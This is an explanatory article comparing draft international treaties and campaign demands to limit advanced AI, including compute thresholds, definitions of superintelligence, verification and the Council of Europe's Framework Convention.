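# Draft texts and model provisions for an international AI treaty

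## Which treaty texts exist and how to read them

An international AI treaty is an agreement between states, binding under international law, on how they and the companies under their jurisdiction may build or use artificial intelligence. The only one so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which has not yet entered into force. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI systems may become. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have written texts for a treaty on advanced AI, none of which has legal force. Some are complete drafts with numbered articles, while others are little more than lists of what a treaty should contain. Most respond to the fear that developers will create superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone can control it.

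### The parts of a treaty

Treaties tend to follow a set order. The preamble gives the states' reasons for acting, and the definitions fix the meaning of the terms. The obligations come next, then the institutions that supervise them, and then the final clauses, which govern how states join, amend and leave the treaty.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* follows this order closely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, put it online in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the preamble, the states declare themselves "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone. The preamble creates no duties, but lawyers use preambles to interpret the articles that do. Article I contains the general ban, Article II defines terms, and Article III sets up a new international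 agency. Articles IV to XIII cover the specific limits, inspections and enforcement, and the last two articles cover amendment and withdrawal.

Definitions need close reading because much of a treaty's effect can depend on them. The MIRI book draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a system against that standard. In practice, enforcement would therefore rely on a second clause, which treats any AI development that breaks the draft's limits without the agency's authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. The earlier compute-cap draft, from 2023, has a broader definition, which covers any AI that outperforms humans in most or all domains.

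The verbs in a treaty text also determine what states must do. Under the 2023 compute-cap draft, states undertake to prohibit AI systems above a certain size, which is a duty to reach a result. They undertake only to negotiate in good faith on the agency that would verify the ban, so a state could keep all of these promises and the agency might still not exist.

Drafters usually move technical detail into annexes, which are easier to revise than the articles. Most of the annexes to the MIRI book draft have not been written yet, and MIRI describes many of the numbers in the main text as best guesses that need further study. It left them in the articles to make the draft feel concrete. The commentary after each article explains MIRI's choices and would not be part of a signed treaty.

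A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. First its representative signs, which signals support and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it ratifies. The state consents to the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede, which has the same effect as ratification. A state that has ratified or acceded is a party, and any other state is a non-party. A party's duties start only when the treaty enters into force. Most treaties require a minimum number of ratifications for this, and the 2023 compute-cap draft requires only two.

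Readers can check a full draft in more detail than an outline. They can see who votes, what majority they need and what happens after a breach, and they can draw conclusions from gaps. If a full draft has no withdrawal clause, for example, states that join would usually have no right to leave under general treaty law. If an outline or a list of recommended provisions lacks the clause, it is only unfinished on that point. Some outlines also leave things open on purpose. A framework convention sets aims, principles and institutions, and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols.

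### Training compute

Several of the texts regulate AI by training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its output. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that drafters write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

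The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's revised treaty text. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 128 years to do this computation, and a thousand would need about 47 days. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom reach their top speed.

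The same calculation explains why treaty drafters care about chips. Training compute is hard to observe from outside, but chips are physical objects, and the number of chips in a building limits how much training can happen there in a given time. Scher and colleagues would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, from monitoring. Such a cluster would need at least eight years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1.

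Two drafts with the same number may set slightly different limits because they count operations differently. The 2023 compute-cap draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI texts use the higher of two figures, the total converted to 16-bit operations or the raw count in whatever format the developer used. They also have a separate category for post-training, which is further training of a model after its first large training run. This category includes any additional training of a model that existed before the treaty.

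Compute measures the effort that went into a model and only indirectly what it can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve, so a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time.

### The drafts and their authors

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published the compute-cap draft in November 2023 under the title "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". They offered its thirteen articles as a template for world leaders, and wanted others to strengthen the draft and describe the compute limits in more detail. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) also came from civil society. Its full text no longer appears to be available, so it is the hardest proposal to compare with the others.

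Two texts from 2024 take a broader view. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich held a summit that July with Globethics, an ethics foundation, and then published a draft convention on AI, data and human rights. According to IEAI's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights*, the draft brings together the views of more than 50 experts and now "belongs to the global community". Its supporters think existing rules leave a gap. *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026), by Globethics and RAIN-Africa, criticizes current AI regulation as fragmented, led by Western countries and unevenly enforced. Also in 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges.

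In 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a "conditional treaty." It would permit AI development above a compute threshold subject to audits, and auditors could trigger a pause if they found the risks unacceptable.

MIRI wrote the book draft partly because members of the US House of Representatives and Senate had asked what legislation would help. MIRI had more to offer on ambitious measures than on ones that could pass soon, and its technical governance team wrote the draft for a world whose leaders already take the danger seriously. The team writes, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law." They call the text a starting point and say they may have made "some foolish mistakes". They also expect that in practice the provisions would be divided among several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons, where separate agreements created the inspection agency,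 banned proliferation and limited American and Soviet arsenals.

The MIRI agreement, the revised text of November 2025, has four authors, all on the same team. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that it still has fifteen articles, and much of the wording is identical to the book draft. The largest change is that a coalition led by the United States and China replaces an agency open to all parties as the governing body. The list of definitions grows from sixteen to twenty, adding three compute thresholds and a whitelist of approved training techniques. In a smaller change, the central ban goes from each party "shall not develop" superintelligence to each party "does not develop" it. Lawyers usually read "shall" as a sign of a binding duty, so negotiators would want to settle what the present tense means, although other articles still use "shall".

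Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it and said that the political will did not exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) repeated all of this in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. By then the assessment was eight months old, and they themselves expect the field to change quickly. Publication in conference proceedings makes the text easier for scholars to cite and criticise, but it does not give its authors a mandate from any state.

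At least one further text, *The A.I. Accords*, appeared in 2026. Dated 6 June, it is an article-by-article "model international policy instrument" that covers human rights, peace and security. Its authorship is unclear. The introduction describes it as a vocabulary for public debate that does not claim to be law anywhere.

No government wrote any of these texts. They can show whether a rule can be put into words and whether the parts of a regime fit together, but they are poor evidence of what states would accept, because no state had to make concessions to produce them. In the table, a dash marks a detail that is uncertain or does not apply.

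| Text | Date | Authors | Form | Articles | Intended parties | Central obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | November 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | Full draft | 13 | All states | Prohibit AI above a compute limit, and human-level AI and superintelligence outright |
| TAISC | — | Civil-society authors | Treaty proposal | — | — | Cooperate on AI safety |
| Munich draft | 2024 | IEAI and Globethics, with experts | Draft convention | — | States worldwide | Bring AI and data use into line with human rights |
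| CIGI proposal | 2024 | CIGI | Outline of a framework convention | — | States worldwide | Agree on aims and institutions, then negotiate protocols |
| Conditional treaty | 2025 | Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Recommended provisions | — | — | Audit development above a compute threshold and pause it if the risks are unacceptable |
| MIRI book draft | 2025 | MIRI | Full draft with commentary | 15 | All states | Do not build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances toward it |
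| MIRI agreement | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Full draft with commentary | 15 | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | The same ban, under a US–Chinese coalition |
| *The A.I. Accords* | June 2026 | Unclear | Model instrument | — | — | Observe principles on human rights, responsibility, peace and security |

### The Council of Europe Convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The text is technology-neutral, which the Council of Europe says should help it last. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects principles such as privacy, equality and accountability. They must give people enough information to challenge decisions that rest substantially on an AI system, and they must repeatedly assess the risks to human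 rights and democracy. The Convention also provides for bans or moratoria on particular applications.

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each party chooses between applying the Convention's provisions directly and taking "other measures" to the same end. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures.

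The Convention's exclusions matter more for a comparison with the drafts. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though such activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company's training of a very large, unreleased model would probably count as research and development, and the MIRI drafts are mainly meant to stop such training.

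Twenty states and the EU have signed the Convention, but it is not in force as of early December 2026. According to Eunews, it takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification on 23 October. Even if four more had followed the next day, the three-month wait would have lasted into 2027. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of those four must come from member states. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the first party, although strictly a treaty has no parties until it is in force. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

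## What open letters and campaigns asked a treaty to say

Campaigners began calling for an AI treaty at about the same time as researchers began drafting one, and some people did both. The campaigners' demands vary in how specific they are. Some include a mechanism that a lawyer could turn into a treaty article, such as a compute limit or an inspection agency. Others include only an outcome, usually a ban on superintelligence, or a process, such as opening negotiations. The most detailed demands came early, and the demand with the most signatures is among the least specific.

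### The 2023 open letter

In October 2023, just before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, a small group led by Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, published the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* at aitreaty.org. The signatories urged governments to develop and ratify a treaty with four components. The first was a set of international thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure to lower them as algorithms improve. The second was a "CERN for AI Safety", a joint laboratory named after the European particle-physics centre. Third, countries would get access to safe models through APIs, which let outsiders use a model without holding a copy of it, so that they had less reason to race. Fourth, a compliance commission would monitor whether states kept to the treaty.

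The organisers' press release, PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), gives no total number of signatories but lists twelve "highly notable" ones, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese governance expert Yi Zeng, and Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic. The release leaves out access to safe models and adds a request for a working group at the summit to develop a blueprint for the treaty. That was the only demand with a date, and the summit ended instead with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed and which, as PauseAI notes, is not a binding treaty.

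Of the four components, the falling threshold comes closest to a usable clause. It has a unit of measurement and a rule for revision, but no starting number and no body to do the revising. The word "threshold" was also ambiguous. One reader of *Urging an International AI Treaty* asked whether it meant a maximum that nobody could exceed, and got the answer "That is my interpretation, yes." The press release also refers to limits, but Bengio's statement in it says that above some level of computation, companies should be "demonstrably safe". On that reading, a company could cross the threshold if it passed a safety test.

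A maximum leads to a treaty like the 2023 compute-cap draft, while a safety test leads to the conditional treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025. People who disagreed about which to choose could all sign the letter.

Bilge was also the lead author of TAISC, a draft treaty that the press release calls a first attempt at a concrete blueprint. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, reviews treaty proposals made since 2023, including TAISC and PauseAI's, before recommending its own provisions.

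### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI, a protest movement, wants a global halt to the training of the most powerful general AI models until developers know how to make them safe. Its proposal is a policy document with no list of signatories or deadline. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty signed by all UN member states and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval for every deployment and every new training run above a certain size, for example one billion parameters. PauseAI would permit training of general models above 10¹² parameters or 10²⁵ FLOP only if developers could guarantee safety, which means nobody could ever train them if the safety problem turned out to be unsolvable.

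The 2024 version also covered any model likely to exceed the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. PauseAI (2025) replaced that comparison in the February 2025 version with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The change matters because a compute limit alone would allow some capable models. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the permitted compute, so a test score might be the only way to cover a model like it. But the rule applies to the score a developer expects before training, so inspectors would have to check a forecast. A developer could also deliberately lower a model's score.

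PauseAI's text comes closer to a draft treaty than any other campaign text. It lists ways to detect forbidden training, including chip tracking, energy monitoring, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections of data centres and chip factories. It also suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving hardware, in case ordinary computers one day suffice to train a superintelligence. It does not provide a test for the safety guarantee on which the rest of the proposal depends.

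PauseAI's 2025 version dropped the requirement that all UN members sign and asked for a new treaty-making process that would be fast and that no single country could veto. A voting rule can stop one country from blocking the adoption of a text, but it cannot make the United States or China ratify it. Because PauseAI considers the involvement of both countries crucial, each would keep a veto in practice.

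### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* came out in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here means a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories in the first days. By mid-2026, the campaign had the support of over 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations, including PauseAI. The individual signatories include the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

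The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, and its organisers offer examples but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some could go into a treaty with little editing, such as a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI. Others would need much more work. One would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation, and a drafter would have to decide how much improvement is significant and whose authorisation counts. Developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so a loose definition could either forbid common practice or permit anything a manager had approved.

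The organisers are firmer on institutions. They want any future treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body set up by the parties to oversee implementation. A drafter could use these three demands as chapter headings.

The call asks for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but its organisers' suggested next steps for that date are only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Starting talks in December 2026 would be enough for those next steps, but judging by other treaties, an agreement would still be years away. As of early December 2026, states have no binding agreement on red lines.

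### Calls for a ban

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, had organised their one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably. They set no deadline and do not mention a treaty.

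The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000. The count on the statement itself has reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

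A drafter would get little from the Statement beyond the ban itself. It is unclear what the ban would cover. The Statement's introduction describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin's press release uses "most", which would make the ban apply sooner. The conditions for lifting the ban are also unclear. FLI supported its case with a US poll in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A treaty would have to specify whose public counts and who declares that a scientific consensus exists. The disagreement over the 2023 letter has also recurred, this time over the word "prohibition". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

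Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, doubts that the conditions can work. As Marketing AI Institute reports, Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Ball infers that the ban would require an officially approved institution to build it, and considers government control of such a project "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". This does not necessarily follow, because scientists might reach a consensus through theory or experiments on weaker systems. A drafter could also make the ban permanent unless the parties amended the treaty, though the Statement's two conditions would then have no legal effect. Ball's objection still matters for drafting, because if the ban can end, the treaty has to specify what research may continue in the meantime and who may do it.

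FLI has since become more concrete. In the September 2026 *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, FLI head Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and before release, to make companies liable for harm, and to exclude from its market those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These mechanisms are usable, but they are for national governments, with no treaty to coordinate them.

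ControlAI, a nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, has campaigned mainly among lawmakers. Its two parliamentary statements ask for different things. Its UK *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the British government to introduce the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful AI systems. It does not ask for a treaty. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that, after more than 160 meetings, the statement had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, with 93 in the UK Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

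The Canadian statement, which followed in June 2026, does ask for a treaty or something like one. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls on the country to negotiate a ban on superintelligent AI with other states, under a "trust but verify" regime. That phrase is an arms-control slogan, and it commits the supporters to verification without specifying what form it should take. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* puts the number of supporters at more than 30, from several parties, including the Liberal MPs Judy Sgro and Steven Guilbeault and the Conservative William Stevenson. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so the total probably includes some who are not named.

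In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published on 24 June, Miotti (2026) argued that states could monitor a ban because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips, and because satellites can see large data centres. Each party would prevent development on its own territory, and the parties could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders. The article offers more detail than the parliamentary statements but is less precise than the draft Miotti co-wrote in 2023, which included a compute limit that the article lacks. In a second article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published on 23 September, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

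Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in the UK and Canada who call for binding limits, "up to a ban". This figure does not show support for a treaty, since most of these lawmakers signed the British statement. There is better evidence of support for one in the UK. On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also asked him to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence in the UK, which the government does not support. Lawmakers in Washington unveiled a bill for a permanent US ban the same month, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. National bills now propose bans, while an international ban is still only a request.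 A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, recommends that the UK pass a ban at home first and then form a coalition of states.

### Whether political will must come first

| Demand | Date | What supporters want | Support | Deadline | Use to a drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter at aitreaty.org | October 2023 | A treaty with compute thresholds, a joint laboratory, access to safe models and a compliance commission | Twelve notable names; no total in the press release | Working group at the November 2023 summit | Mechanisms |
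| PauseAI's proposal | October 2024, revised February 2025 | A global pause above set limits, under an international agency | No list of signatories | None | Mechanisms |
| Red Lines call | September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines | Over 300 figures and 90 organisations | End of 2026 | Process, with an outline of institutions |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | At least 71,390 signatures | None | Outcome |
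| ControlAI's Canadian statement | June 2026 | Negotiations on a verified ban | More than 30 MPs and senators | None | Outcome and process |
| British parliamentarians' letter | September 2026 | A national ban and an international agreement | More than 70 MPs and peers | UK presidency of the G20 in 2027 | Outcome and process |

These texts can be criticised for avoiding the hard clauses. Signing them does not commit anyone to accept foreign inspectors or give up a planned data centre, and no text in the table sets out voting rules or the terms on which a state may leave. A large number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of support for any actual treaty, since someone who wants superintelligence banned may still oppose the inspections that would make a ban credible.

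Campaigners reply that political will has to come first. Geoffrey Odlum, a former US diplomat who worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, signed the 2023 letter and called a treaty feasible. Odlum added in the PRWeb release that "we only lack the political will" of the leading technology powers. Miotti said much the same in 2026, adding that most policymakers do not yet recognise the danger. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, and reports briefings for more than 400 of them in four countries. If so, a dispute over inspection rights would have been premature in most parliaments.

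This is a fair defence of short letters but a weaker one of vague letters, because specifying a ban or a safety test takes only a few words and determines what the political will is for. Drafting also does not have to wait for political will. MIRI published full articles while conceding that the will to adopt them did not exist. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could within a few years make the work of building superintelligence too small to monitor. Governments persuaded late would then have little time to negotiate definitions and inspection rights from scratch.

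## Compute limits and bans on superintelligence

Each of the three full drafts contains two bans. The capability ban forbids any AI that can do certain things, and the compute ban forbids training above a certain number of operations, whatever the resulting model can do. The capability ban covers what the drafters fear, but inspectors cannot apply it in time because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but they use compute as "an available proxy".

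In the 2023 compute-cap draft, states agree to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" AI, and separately to prohibit any system above a compute limit. Both bans cover civilian and military projects. A future agency could lift the compute limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. No clause lets the agency lift the first ban, so the parties would still have to change the treaty to allow superintelligence.

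*Article I* of the MIRI book draft prohibits developing or deploying superintelligence, or seeking to do either, so a state could breach it even if its project fails. Parties must also not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. The words "as described in this Treaty" limit this duty to activities that later articles regulate. The MIRI agreement keeps all of these elements.

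### Definitions of superintelligence

The 2023 draft defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans in most or all domains, and lists social skills, strategic thinking and scientific research as possible examples. Its definition of human-level AI only requires matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Neither definition specifies which humans to compare AI with, and an average adult is a much lower standard than a leading specialist.

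The definition of human-level AI is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series by a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A lawyer could make a fairly strong case that today's leading models already match people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. If that argument held, any party with such a model on its territory would be in breach on the day the treaty took effect.

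MIRI defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, which overlaps only partly with the 2023 definition. An AI that outperformed people at most kinds of work but could not wipe them out would be superintelligence under the 2023 draft but not under the MIRI texts. A specialised system that could design and release a deadly virus without human help might be superintelligence only under the MIRI texts, though the 2023 draft would still forbid it through a residual category for AI that poses severe security risks. Scher and colleagues use another definition in the introduction to their paper, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but only the definition in Article II would be binding.

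### What the presumption does for proof

If inspectors found a company training a large model in an undeclared data centre, and the treaty contained only a capability ban, the accusing state would have to show that the model could destroy humanity or that the company was trying to build one that could. The company would reply that it was building an office assistant, which would be hard to disprove.

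The MIRI texts remove this problem by presuming that unauthorised development beyond their limits aims at superintelligence. The accuser has to prove only that the developer exceeded the limits without explicit authorisation. Exceeding the limits already breaches Article IV, so the presumption mainly makes the offence more serious. MIRI explains that parties may act against a state, in extreme cases by force, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to develop superintelligence.

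The text does not say whether an accused state may rebut the presumption by proving an innocent purpose. The words "shall be assumed", with no exception, suggest that it may not. A university that exceeded the banned level of compute because it miscounted its operations would then be treated in law as having tried to build superintelligence, so negotiators would probably want to add an exception for small or accidental overruns. They would also have to settle whether an unreported run below the banned level breaks a "limit" or only a duty to report.

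The presumption does not help against a developer who finds a way to build superintelligence with little compute. That developer would still breach Article I, but the accuser would have to prove capability or intent.

### The thresholds

| Text | Training banned above | Post-training banned above | Regulation starts at | What counts as a FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | 10²⁴ (Moratorium Threshold) | No separate limit | 10²¹ (Danger Threshold) | One 32-bit operation |
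| MIRI book draft | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² | 16-bit equivalent or raw total, whichever is higher |
| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ (Strict Threshold) | 10²³ (Strict Post-training Threshold) | 10²² (Monitored Threshold) | 16-bit equivalent or raw total, whichever is higher |

The MIRI book draft sets the same limits as the agreement, but it states them only as numbers in *Article IV*, while the agreement names them and moves them to the definitions. The two texts differ in how developers get approval for runs below the ban threshold. Under the book draft, the agency is taken to have consented if it does not respond within 30 days.

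Both drafts set a threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but regulation starts at 10²² in MIRI's draft and at a tenth of that, 10²¹, in the 2023 draft. Sixteen H100s at top speed would need about a week to reach 10²² and less than 18 hours to reach 10²¹. MIRI chose its figure so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The 2023 figure would bring a good deal of ordinary university research under regulation.

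The 2023 draft's 32-bit counting rule has a serious flaw, because developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, which are faster. The Chinese developer DeepSeek keeps some parameters of its latest large model in a 4-bit format, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A literal reader could argue that training in these formats involves hardly any FLOP as the treaty defines it and so falls outside the ban. A court would probably reject this argument, since lawyers interpret treaties in light of their purpose, but it would then need a rule for converting lower-precision operations into 32-bit ones. If an 8-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 32-bit one, a run of 4 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations, about the size of DeepSeek-R1's training, would be exactly at the limit and therefore legal.

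MIRI's rule, in *Article II* of the book draft, closes this gap by counting operations both as performed and as converted to 16-bit equivalents, then using the higher total. For example, a run might use 1.5 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations. If each counts as half a 16-bit operation, the converted total is 7.5 × 10²³, which is below the ban's threshold, but the raw total is above it, so the run is illegal. With 32-bit operations, the converted total is higher, so that figure applies. Developers therefore gain nothing by changing formats. The definition does not give the conversion rate, although MIRI's measure of chip speed weights operations by their length in bits.

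The drafts also differ in which compute they count towards the limit. The MIRI limits apply to each training run, while the 2023 limit applies to the compute "required to develop" a system, which could include failed experiments and the generation of training data. The difference could be large. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. On a broad reading of the 2023 draft, a model could exceed the limit even if its final training run stayed well below it.

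### Where existing models fall

Developers often publish how many parameters a model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they trained it on. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives a rough estimate of training compute in FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit.

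Smaller national projects exceed the limit too. The South Korean government supports a model called A.X K2, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a training budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. At 40% of the chips' top 16-bit speed, this would be nearly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller models described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) would be legal under supervision.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may well have taken place since its release in 2025. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

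| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 5 × 10²³ | 0.5 | Calculated from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 | Calculated from *DeepSeek-V4* |
| A.X K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | Calculated from *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | Scher and colleagues |
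| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10²⁵ | 10 | Calculated from *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | Epoch AI |

When Miotti and Wasil proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, GPT-4 had already used about 20 times that much training compute. The limit would always have required states to hold their companies below a level already passed, and the gap has grown. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one.

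### The case for low limits

Scher and colleagues favor a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. A limit that is too low would deprive the world of some useful AI, but they think one that is too high could lead to everyone's death. Arms-control treaties have similarly capped quantities such as the size of underground nuclear tests.

They also want a buffer against better methods, but it is small. They describe DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as near the state of the art in August 2025. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain they cite, it would take about one year, until roughly now, before a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit.

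Recent models fit this trend. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about a year after Kimi K2, and its paper *Kimi K3* reports a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that performs as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but activates at most 16 billion parameters, a third as many. Unless DeepSeek trained it on far more text, it reached the same level with much less compute. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to slow such gains by restricting research, and the agreement also lets officials lower the limits. Without these measures, a limit of 10²⁴ would soon allow models it was meant to prevent.

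### Compute as a measure of capability

Among similar models from the same period, compute predicts ability fairly well. When developers do not disclose their training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from a model's test scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small compared with the factor of 500 between the limit and the largest known run.

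The link is weaker for models that work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI did not apply the method to them. Developers can improve these models' results after training by allowing more computation for each answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports comparable results on reasoning tasks when the smaller model gets a larger "thinking budget". No draft counts the computation used for answering towards its training limit. Scher and colleagues see this trend as a reason for states not to delay.

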